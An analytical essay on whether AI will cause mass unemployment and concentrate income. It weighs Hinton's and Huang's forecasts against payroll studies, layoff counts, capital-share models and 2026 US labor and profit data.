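Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, rejects forecasts of huge job losses. In 2026 he accused technology executives who make them of having a "god complex" and used Hinton's radiology prediction as a cautionary tale, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. At an event for startup founders in July, he said the story of AI destroying jobs was "exactly backwards".

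His main argument is that a job has a purpose, which workers fulfill through many tasks. A radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients, and reading scans is one of the tasks. If AI takes over the reading, hospitals can see more waiting patients, and they need more radiologists and nurses to do it. He also says companies have a backlog of ideas, so if AI writes the code, they will hire more software engineers and attempt more of those ideas.

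The distinction explains why automating a task doesn't necessarily end a job, but by itself it gives no reason to expect as many jobs as before. Typing pools existed to produce letters and reports. Offices still produce them, but the typists are gone because other staff now do their own typing. Huang's argument depends on the backlog, or in other words on demand being elastic. It also assumes that some tasks remain for people. If AI could diagnose the disease, explain it to the patient and choose the treatment, it could fulfil the job's purpose too.

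Huang accepts that some jobs have little purpose beyond a single task. "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you," he told the podcast host Joe Rogan in December 2025, Fortune reports. According to the Chinese technology site 快科技, he also thinks some people may lose work, income or bargaining power before new opportunities appear. So he and Hinton agree more than their tone suggests. Both expect medicine to absorb its productivity gains and narrow, repetitive jobs to disappear. They disagree about how much of the economy resembles radiology and how many tasks AI will eventually leave to people.

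Both men's views deserve some suspicion. Huang sells AI chips and would lose business if fear of unemployment led governments to restrict AI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* raises the possibility that he is "just talking his book". Hinton sells no comparable product, but he has been wrong once in the way Huang describes.

Their quarrel became personal in September 2026, when Huang appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said of Hinton. "Enough predictions." This is unfair, since Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work when most of his colleagues doubted it. In 2012 his student Alex Krizhevsky showed he was right with an image-recognition system trained on two Nvidia graphics cards. That system helped create the market Huang now sells to.

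Much of this exchange was about human survival, not jobs. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse, and Huang replied that the figure had no basis in science. Hinton had called such estimates a "wild guess" on CNN in August. In a Guardian interview in October, he answered Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). That is a reasonable reply about catastrophe, but it has no bearing on employment. Hinton had already answered Huang's argument about jobs on the podcast in June, when he said that some markets are elastic and others are not.

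### Young workers and the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the payroll company ADP's records of millions of American workers to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Exposure is roughly how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or help with. The August 2026 version, with data through June, finds no widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The study finds no comparable gap among experienced workers.

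The gap has grown from 13 percent in the first version, of August 2025, to 16 percent in a later one and 19 percent now. It compares young workers in exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that employers have fired 19 percent of their young staff. If the number of young workers rose from 100 to 110 in less exposed occupations and fell from 100 to 89 in exposed ones, the gap would be 19 percent, and some of it would come from the growth in less exposed occupations. For instance, young home health aides, whose work AI hardly touches, have gained more jobs than older aides, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026).

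Critics question whether AI caused the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations rose before the chatbot's release and did not keep rising from 2023 through 2025. This weakens the case that AI is to blame but doesn't settle it, because unemployment in an occupation is a poor measure of what happens to graduates who never get their first job in it.

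*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) collects further objections. The gap shrinks when researchers account for education, and part of it predates generative AI. Another economist, Tucker, finds a similar decline of 12.4 percent among workers aged 22 to 24 but attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026 that, after they adjust for conditions at each firm, the decline becomes statistically visible only in 2024. They also found exposed occupations no more sensitive to interest rates than others, though their measure of sensitivity is too weak to rule out an effect.

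*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the government's household survey, the Current Population Survey, and finds that the number of young workers in the most exposed occupations between July 2025 and September 2026 was almost the same as in the base period. Employment of young people in other occupations had risen by about 8 percent, and employment of people aged 30 to 49 in the exposed occupations by about 9 percent. These estimates have margins of error of several points, but they suggest that young people have missed out on job growth rather than lost jobs they had.

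This fits with several of these studies, which found that employers have slowed their hiring of juniors. A firm can replace workers without dismissing anyone by not filling posts when people leave. Hinton's first step may therefore be happening in a way that layoff figures don't show, and mostly harming people who have barely started work.

Outside this age group, researchers have found little effect. Esposito and Zhang compare 72 American industries and find that established workplaces in the more exposed industries have lost slightly more employment since late 2022, but the difference is well within the margin of error. They also cite a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who matched data on workers' chatbot use with administrative records and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours after two years. One exception is the data company Revelio Labs, which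 repeats the Stanford design with workers' online profiles and finds a gap of 7 percent for workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Companies' own explanations for job cuts may be unreliable evidence, because a chief executive who says "AI lets us work with fewer people" sounds more impressive to investors than one who admits to hiring too many.

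In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that firms were not replacing workers with AI on any significant scale and that some were probably presenting ordinary layoffs as good news by attributing them to AI. Companies cited AI as the reason for about 55,000 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5 percent of all the cuts they announced. Oxford Economics also pointed out that if AI were replacing many workers, output per remaining worker should be rising unusually fast, and it saw little sign of that.

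Amazon shows how hard it is to tell whether AI caused a layoff. When it cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the reason was culture, not AI. But in June he had told employees to expect a smaller corporate workforce as the company used AI more widely.

More recent totals are higher. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's December article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman thinks AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. Those jobs may not last once the building stops, and few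 laid-off graphic designers will be able to take them.

The count could be too high, if companies use AI as an excuse, or too low, since it omits jobs that companies never filled. Earlier in 2026, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs per month in the most affected industries, down from its previous estimate of 16,000. Both figures are small. Sanders's much-quoted warning that AI could displace nearly 100 million American jobs deserves little weight, because his staff based it partly on estimates from ChatGPT.

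### A forecast with no date

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk slightly, but the unemployment rate was low by historical standards and nowhere near mass unemployment.

This can't refute Hinton's prediction, because he gave neither a rate nor a date, but it does count against some more definite claims. He has compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, where he can see a year or two ahead clearly but not ten, so he should have been able to forecast 2026. In December 2025 he said that AI would become able to replace many more jobs in the coming year. He was right if he meant only that AI would gain the ability, but wrong if he meant that employers would use it to put large numbers of people out of work within the year.

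In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Amodei has since backed away from that claim.

Low unemployment also makes it unlikely that a sudden shock has happened so far. Esposito and Zhang modeled how a 50 percent improvement in the efficiency of AI would affect the economy. When the improvement arrived all at once, paid hours fell by 4.6 percent, which would be obvious in national statistics. When it was spread over seven years, which they think is closer to what is happening, hours fell by at most 0.23 percent before recovering. A drop that small would look the same as no effect in payroll figures. The real economy might not recover as gently, because the recovery in the model depends on assumptions about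 how quickly firms expand and create new products.

The unemployment rate is also an incomplete measure. It counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it misses a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring. A laid-off programmer who now drives a delivery van for half the pay counts as employed.

The best reason not to extrapolate from today's low rate is that AI has improved quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests AI systems on real freelance projects, in fields such as design and data analysis, that clients had paid professionals to do. It measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best system met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos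 5.2* (2026).

The Stanford payroll data end in June 2026, so they mostly record how employers responded to much weaker systems. Also, only about 24 percent of American businesses with employees were using AI by October 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Esposito and Zhang cite.

We can't tell from a high score on freelance projects how many freelancers will lose their work. A client who doesn't know which 41 percent of projects AI will do well has to check the results, and may prefer to pay a person who can be held responsible for them. But checking is often cheaper than commissioning the work, so a client could try AI first and hire a person only when it fails. If every client did that and the number of projects stayed the same, freelancers would lose about two-fifths of this kind of work. They would lose less if the lower price led clients to commission many more projects.

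Whether displaced workers find new jobs, and how quickly, matters even more than how many there are. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that AI could displace about 15 million Americans, or 9 percent of the workforce, over ten years. That is 125,000 people a month. If each found another job within four months, only about 500,000 would be out of work at any time, adding roughly 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If none ever did, the rate would be about nine points higher after ten years, and the United States would have higher unemployment than in any year since 1940.

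## Will profits soar while most people become poorer?

Layoffs on the scale Hinton expects would not guarantee a "huge rise in profits". The insurance company described earlier doubled its profit by replacing staff with AI, but only because it could keep charging the same prices. The table below shows a similar firm that rents AI for 10 and halves its wage bill of 60. If its rivals rent the same AI and they all cut prices until profit returns to 15, buyers save 20 and the labor share is 37.5 percent.

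The AI supplier may also take the gain. If only one company sells software good enough for the job, it can charge nearly all of the 30 that the firm saves on wages.

| | Before AI | Prices hold | Rivals cut prices | Only one AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Payment for AI | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Other costs | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
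| Profit | 15 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Labor share | 60% | 30% | 37.5% | 30% |

The firm's workers lose 30 in every case, and competition determines who gets that money. Hinton's forecast about profits therefore holds only if competition is weak among the firms that use AI or among those that sell it.

Workers are also customers, so lower prices offset some of their lost pay. If every firm in a country did what this one did, competition were fierce, and workers did all the buying, workers together would lose 30 in pay and save 20 from lower prices, leaving them 10 short. They could make up that 10 if the people who lost their jobs found new ones at a third of their old wages. Under strong competition, workers as a group therefore become poorer only if most of the displaced stay out of work or take very badly paid jobs.

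Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe two ways AI can widen inequality. First, innovators can keep part of the value of their invention as profit, like the single supplier in the table. Second, a new technology changes what labor, capital and land can earn, even where nobody has a monopoly. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off, but a market doesn't make them do so.

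### Ricardo changes his mind

Workers can lose even if profits don't rise. The British economist David Ricardo showed this in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had previously thought machines benefited every class, but now wrote that replacing human labor with them was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

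His example is a capitalist who has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on food and other necessities for the workers, who produce £15,000 worth of the same goods each year. The capitalist lives on the difference of £2,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of goods. After he takes his usual £2,000, £5,500 is left to support workers the following year. He still has £20,000, because the machine is worth £7,500, and he still earns £2,000 a year, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people as before.

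Ricardo expected the harm to be milder in practice because he thought inventors introduce machines gradually and owners mostly pay for them from new savings, not from the money that used to support workers. His example also leaves out the possibility that cheaper goods let the owner save more and hire again later. Still, the example shows that Hinton's fourth step can be true even if his third is false.

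### How capital's share grows

The firm example takes the AI as given. To see what happens as a whole economy accumulates more machines, software and data centers, economists often use this formula:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labor. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much production relies on capital. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily capital can take the place of labor. If owners and workers each receive what an extra unit of their capital or labor adds to output, their incomes have this ratio:

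capital income ÷ labor income = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

As capital accumulates, *K*/*L* rises. That increases capital's share only if the exponent is positive, which requires an elasticity above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, machines accumulate faster than people can use them, and the return on each machine drops so much that capital's share falls.

Suppose output is 100, of which workers get 60, and capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

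| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Capital's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 | 6% | 146 |
| 1 | 251 | 40% | 151 |
| 2 | 348 | 68% | 112 |

Wages rise in all three rows, even where the labor share falls from 60 percent to 32 percent. This counts against Hinton's claim that most people will become "poorer". Accumulating capital can leave workers far behind the owners, but in this formula it doesn't reduce workers' pay.

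Pay falls if AI changes production by taking over tasks, which we can represent crudely as a rise in *a*. With an elasticity of 2 and no extra capital, raising *a* from 0.4 to 0.7 leaves output at 100 and cuts wages from 60 to 30. Capital then has to grow almost sixfold to bring wages back to 60, by which time output has quadrupled to 400. Until then, workers would be poorer than before. So Hinton could be right about the years in which AI spreads quickly, even if pay recovers later.

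Most estimates put the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. Those estimates cover 1961 to 2017, when no machine could write a legal brief or answer a customer's complaint. They are good evidence about the tools of that period, but we can't infer much from them about AI that can do whole jobs.

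### Higher pay, vanishing share

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Daron Acemoglu, has worked out what happens if AI can eventually do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which either people or computers can do any kind of work, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Some work is a *bottleneck*, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is *supplementary*, because growth can continue without more of it.

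In the long run computers do at least part of all the bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, output then depends on a simple sum:

output = *A* × (computing power + the computing power needed to replace human workers)

Here *A* is the output that one unit of computing power produces. People still earn something, because their work frees computing power for other uses. Suppose it would take 60 units of computing power to replace all human labor, the economy has 40 units, and *A* is 1. Output is then 100, and workers earn 60 percent of it. If computing power grows to 540 units, output is 600 and workers still earn 60, which is only 10 percent of the total. As computing power keeps growing, their share approaches zero.

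Restrepo also argues that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AI. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they used to earn. In a competitive economy, everyone already works where they add the most to output, so the group must already be producing, and earning, at least that much outside the zone.

This is the most direct theoretical challenge to the claim that most people will become poorer, but it relies on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and electricity, and data center operators might outbid them for both. Restrepo accepts this exception but thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That should reassure people who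 own land more than people who rent.

Some people can also lose a lot of pay even when total pay rises. If algorithms improve faster than the supply of computing power forces firms to ration it, Restrepo expects pay to drop suddenly for people whose last tasks AI learns to do, while people whose work it can't yet do earn temporary premiums. A majority could lose during such a transition even if total pay rose.

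Restrepo's own figures suggest that a labor share near zero is a long way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. Today's computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. The comparison may mislead, since a computer can do some jobs with far less calculation than a brain uses. Restrepo discloses in the paper that he is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

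### Capital in the 22nd century

Restrepo mostly leaves aside the question of who owns the computers, which the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up in December 2025. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital raised wages and lowered the return on capital, but they expect him to be right once AI and robots can fully replace labor.

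They compare capital to water in a desert. If a few families own all the oases, they earn a lot from selling water. But if they keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, the price collapses and everyone else benefits. Capital has behaved like this because it needed workers to use it, but robots that can build and run other robots would stay valuable however many there were.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. They put it at 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, and at 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

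The real outcome could be more unequal, because the rich and the poor own different assets. About half of what the poorer half of Americans own is real estate, mostly their homes, and AI does not make an ordinary house more productive. The rich hold more company shares and can also invest in private companies that most people can't buy into. Trammell and Patel report that such companies' share of corporate capital in the United States has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If the rich go on saving more and earning more on what they save, the gap will widen with every generation.

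They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, an argument they credit to another paper by Korinek and Stiglitz. A poor country can grow quickly by importing machines for workers who have few. If machines can run without workers, this advantage disappears. A call center in Manila now brings foreign money into the Philippines, but if AI replaces it, much of that money will go to the owners of the AI. Hinton didn't say which country's people he meant by "most people", and his forecast may be more plausible for the world than for the United States.

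The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent. People add to the capital stock only while the return exceeds depreciation plus the compensation they want for waiting. The return falls as capital accumulates, so owners might stop adding to it when capital's share is 60 or 70 percent, and labor would still matter. Albrecht also notes that rapid progress makes last year's chips obsolete, which raises the return investors need. He calls an economy with no labor income at all a "knife-edge" and says the writer Séb Krier has reached much the same conclusion.

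If capital in the formula above starts out worth three years of output, its 40 percent share amounts to a return of about 13 percent a year. Savers keep adding capital until the return falls to 9 percent, which covers the 5 percent of its value that capital loses each year and the 4 percent savers want for waiting. With an elasticity of 2, capital's share is then 59 percent, and total wages are 47 percent higher than at the start. If capital becomes obsolete sooner and loses 8 percent of its value a year, its share rises only to 44 percent.

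But Albrecht's "knife-edge" is too strong, because Trammell and Patel's outcome would follow from a wide range of values. If AI also takes over enough tasks to push *a* above about 0.52, the return never falls to 9 percent, no matter how much capital there is, so accumulation continues indefinitely and the labor share falls toward zero. A shortage of land or energy could still prevent this. Albrecht is also wrong to say that labor would be worthless if capital could replace it perfectly. In Restrepo's model, a worker whom a computer can replace is still worth the cost of the computer.

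In *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson disputes the scenario itself. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine that AI could do everything while property law stayed the same. He also points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after farming stopped needing most of them. The farming argument assumes that AI will leave people something new to do, which Hinton, Trammell and Patel doubt. The property argument is stronger, because a billionaire's claim to a thousand robot factories has value only if courts and police enforce it. But if such claims did collapse, that would be no reason to expect ordinary people to get the factories.

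### Cheaper goods

Economists who are less worried than Hinton often reply that AI will make things cheaper, so people will be able to buy more even if their pay stagnates. Historical evidence supports this reply. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

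How much this helps depends on what gets cheaper. If AI halves the price of goods and services that make up a quarter of a family's spending, the family's cost of living falls by 12.5 percent. That more than makes up for a 10 percent pay cut but does little for someone who has lost a job. Legal advice, software and tutoring may well become much cheaper, but rent takes up far more of most poor families' budgets, and it depends heavily on land, which AI can't create.

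Falling behind can also make people poorer in absolute terms when they compete with the rich for something scarce. If a family spends 30 percent of its income on rent and richer newcomers push the rent up by half, rent takes another 15 percent of its income. Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich would want ordinary houses. They are probably right about most suburbs, but less clearly so about cities like San Francisco, where well-paid technology workers already compete with everyone else for apartments.

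### Workers who own shares

Many Americans own part of the companies that might replace them, through pension funds and retirement accounts. Trammell and Patel say 42 percent had no money in the stock market in 2022, which means about 58 percent had some. A nurse whose pension fund owns Microsoft shares gains when Microsoft's profits rise.

Most American households own very little stock. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares and mutual funds held by households, while the poorer half own about 1 percent. Even a fairly large retirement account is a poor substitute for a salary. Suppose a 45-year-old accountant who earns $60,000 a year has saved $100,000 and the stock market doubles. If the accountant can safely spend 4 percent of the savings each year, the gain provides an extra $4,000 a year. Replacing the salary would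 take $1.5 million in savings.

Pension funds weaken the claim that only "rich people" gain. In principle, they could also spread the gains without changing who manages the firms, but at present the gains they pass on are too small to protect most people who lose their jobs.

### Who would buy the products?

If most people are out of work, companies may struggle to find customers. Hinton made a version of this point on Newsnight when he said that unemployed people buy less. But this doesn't give any single firm much reason to keep its workers. A supermarket that replaces its cashiers saves all their wages and loses very little in sales, because cashiers spend only a little of their pay there. The rest of the lost spending would have gone to other businesses.

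The point about customers does count against a huge rise in total profits. In the 1930s the Polish economist Michał Kalecki showed how profits depend on what owners spend. Suppose an economy has no government or foreign trade, and workers spend everything they earn. Output is 100, and workers earn and spend 60. Owners spend 20 on consumption and 20 on new machines and buildings, and their profits are 40. If all firms cut total wages to 40 and owners spend as much as before, workers buy 20 less, output falls to 80, and profits are still 40. One firm may gain by cutting wages, but when all firms do it, their total sales fall by as much as their wage bills.

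For total profits to rise to 60, owners would have to spend 60. They could do that by building data centers and buying yachts, and an economy could run for a long time on such demand. Government borrowing would help too. So high profits can coexist with mass unemployment, as Hinton argues, but only if owners spend or invest a great deal. If they become nervous and hoard their money, profits fall along with wages.

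### The American figures so far

American workers now receive the smallest share of output in data going back to 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, puts the labor share of the nonfarm business sector at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from the previous low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter.

Most of the fall in the labor share happened before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a share of 66.2 percent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9 percent for early 2000. On these figures, roughly 7 to 10 points of the 11-point drop since 2000 had happened by the time the share reached its 2010s range. Economists have blamed that earlier decline on trade with China, weaker unions,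 growing market power and older kinds of automation, but haven't settled how much each contributed.

The average worker has not become poorer. Hourly pay, including benefits and adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7 percent in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. But the gain in pay is small, and in August the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had reported a fall of 0.1 percent over the four quarters to June. An average can also rise because a few people's pay has soared, so the figures don't show whether most people are better off.

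Profits have done far better. Corporate earnings were $4.42 trillion in the third quarter at an annual rate, up 23 percent in a year in which the economy grew by 6 percent before adjusting for inflation (EconoTimes, *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP*, 2026). Profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, little more than half of the second quarter's $384 billion increase (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, calls Wall Street's expectation of further large gains a bad bet.

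After-tax profits were 12.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter, up from 5.8 percent in 2000, according to Baker (2026) in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*. The comparison exaggerates the trend because 2000 was a poor year for profits, but the share has also risen since the end of 2024, when it was 10.7 percent.

Wealth has also become more concentrated. The Federal Reserve estimated that the richest 1 percent of households owned about 32 percent of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, up from about 23 percent in 1989. The poorer half owned about 2.5 percent.

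These figures look much like the start of what Hinton predicted, but AI's part in them is hard to establish. Baker finds that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303 percent in computers and electronics, 270 percent in the information industry, 292 percent in chemicals (largely drugs), and 590 percent in fossil fuels. AI may explain much of the first two increases but can hardly explain the others. Early effects of AI are also only one possible reason for the recent growth in productivity, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, which also lists other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff.

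Savings on wages can account for only a small part of the rise in profits. If employers saved $100,000 a year on each of the 208,000 people whose layoffs they have attributed to AI since May 2023, they would save about $21 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of the roughly $830 billion by which profits rose in the latest year. The layoff count leaves out jobs that employers never filled, but even if the true number were ten times as high, replacing workers would account for only a quarter of the rise.

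AI has probably raised profits more through companies' spending on it than through their use of it. Suppose a technology company buys chips for $10 billion that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to produce. The chipmaker records a $7 billion profit immediately, while the buyer records a cost of $2 billion a year for five years. Their combined profit rises by $5 billion in the first year, even if the chips have earned nothing. In each of the next four years, it is $2 billion lower unless the chips earn enough to cover that year's cost. Some of today's record profits may therefore disappear if companies stop spending so heavily on AI, whatever happens to jobs.

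Chips that wear out quickly also affect the labor share, because official statisticians measure it against output before depreciation. The money a company needs to replace old chips is part of that output, but neither workers nor owners get to spend it.

### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about three cents for every dollar of revenue, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). One would expect a profit if AI companies were already taking the gains, especially since Anthropic's revenue had grown to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, and it mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

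Much of what customers pay Anthropic goes to data center owners, and from them to chipmakers. Nvidia had a net profit of about $73 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, well before Anthropic's revenue took off. Competition between AI companies may help their customers, but all these companies need chips, and few firms can make the best ones.

Anthropic's investors may nevertheless be doing well. The company's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Such a charge usually arises when the shares become more valuable, so the lenders' gain appears as a loss for the company. But this gain is only on paper, and investors will lose it if the expected profits never come.

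One quarter's results can't show what a company growing this fast will eventually earn, or how much its customers gained. Those customers presumably expected more than $17 billion worth of benefit from what they bought. Some of that benefit will have become higher profits for them and some lower prices for their own customers, but Anthropic's accounts don't show how much went to each.

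## Is the economic system at fault, or the technology?

Even if Hinton's forecast came true in full, that would not show that capitalism was to blame. On his account, the harm requires both AI and the rules under which people own and use it. Removing either one would prevent the harm or greatly reduce it, so we can't assign blame by asking which was necessary.

The figures below are invented. They measure inequality in a country by the share of income going to its richest tenth. The country may or may not have AI, and its institutions may or may not spread income widely through strong unions, taxes on profits and generous benefits.

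| Share of income going to the richest tenth | Institutions that share little | Institutions that share a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 45% | 30% |
| With AI | 65% | 35% |

Suppose the country has AI and shares little, so the richest tenth get 65 percent. They would get 35 percent with the same AI under other institutions, and 45 percent with the same institutions but no AI. Since either change would reduce inequality, one person could look at this table and blame capitalism and not AI, another could say the reverse, and neither would be wrong about the facts.

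If we blame whichever cause makes the bigger difference, the answer depends on where we start. AI adds 20 points where institutions share little and 5 where they share a lot. If a country at 30 percent gets AI and later dismantles its institutions, AI accounts for 5 points of the rise to 65 and the dismantling for 30. If it dismantles them before AI arrives, the dismantling accounts for 15 points and AI for 20. The United States shared less than most rich countries long before it had generative AI, so counting the changes in the order they happened would put more of the blame on AI.

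People often blame an outcome on whichever of its causes was unusual. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that we blame a fire on a dropped cigarette and not on the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed both, because oxygen is always there. By the same reasoning, people would blame AI for inequality, since AI is new and private ownership is centuries old. Hinton blames capitalism instead, so he needs another reason for singling it out.

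### The missing premise

Hinton probably blames capitalism rather than AI because institutions are the part people can and should change. When a neglected dike fails in a storm, the town blames the officials who neglected it, because nobody could have stopped the storm. This reasoning applies to AI only if the same AI would do less harm under other institutions, people can change those institutions in time, and stopping AI is impossible or would mean giving up too much.

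Hinton came close to blaming the economic system rather than AI on Bloomberg TV in October 2025. Asked whether he would go back in time and stop AI from developing, he first said that he didn't know. Ma quotes him as saying that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "which are only good for bad things," can do tremendous good in health care and education. He said the problem depends "on how we organize society." But if he is unsure whether AI is worth having, there is less reason to put all the blame on institutions.

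The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders have fewer doubts. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), they imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could use that time to listen to patients more closely, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives, not the technology, determine which happens. They want to change those incentives, and they criticize proposals to pause AI research for missing the underlying social problems.

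The example is less clear-cut than they suggest. A public hospital with a fixed budget and a long waiting list might also give its doctors more patients. And the managers can fire four doctors out of five only if the AI is good enough. If it can only write up notes, one doctor can't do the work of five, whatever the managers' incentives are.

A reader replied on Schneier's blog that the real problem is what AI can do, since openly available models put hacking tools, and perhaps soon bioweapons, within everyone's reach. That is a good objection about weapons, since a virus is just as deadly whoever owns the laboratory. It is weaker about wages, because unemployment insurance can make a layoff much less harmful. The claim that the harm is "not AI's fault" is therefore more plausible for inequality than for most of the other dangers Hinton warns about.

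### The same machines in different countries

Rich countries adopted computers and industrial robots at about the same time, so comparing inequality in those countries is a rough test of whether institutions affect it. According to the *World Inequality Report 2018*, the richest 1 percent received about 10 percent of pre-tax income in both the United States and Western Europe in 1980. By 2016, their share had risen to about 20 percent in the United States and 12 percent in Western Europe. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who treat untaxed income differently, find a much smaller rise in the United States, so the true gap may be narrower.

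Even so, inequality also rose in Europe. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call the American rise extreme but add that much of the industrialized world has had similar trends. Earnings have become more unequal, pay has stagnated for workers without degrees, and labor's share of income has fallen. Something these countries had in common must have contributed. Technology is an obvious candidate, though their trade with China also grew.

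Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) estimated that between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand American workers cut the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4 percent. Germany used more robots than the United States, yet Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), found no effect on total employment there between 1994 and 2014. German factories lost jobs, but services gained about as many. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in new roles, and firms cut back by hiring fewer young people.

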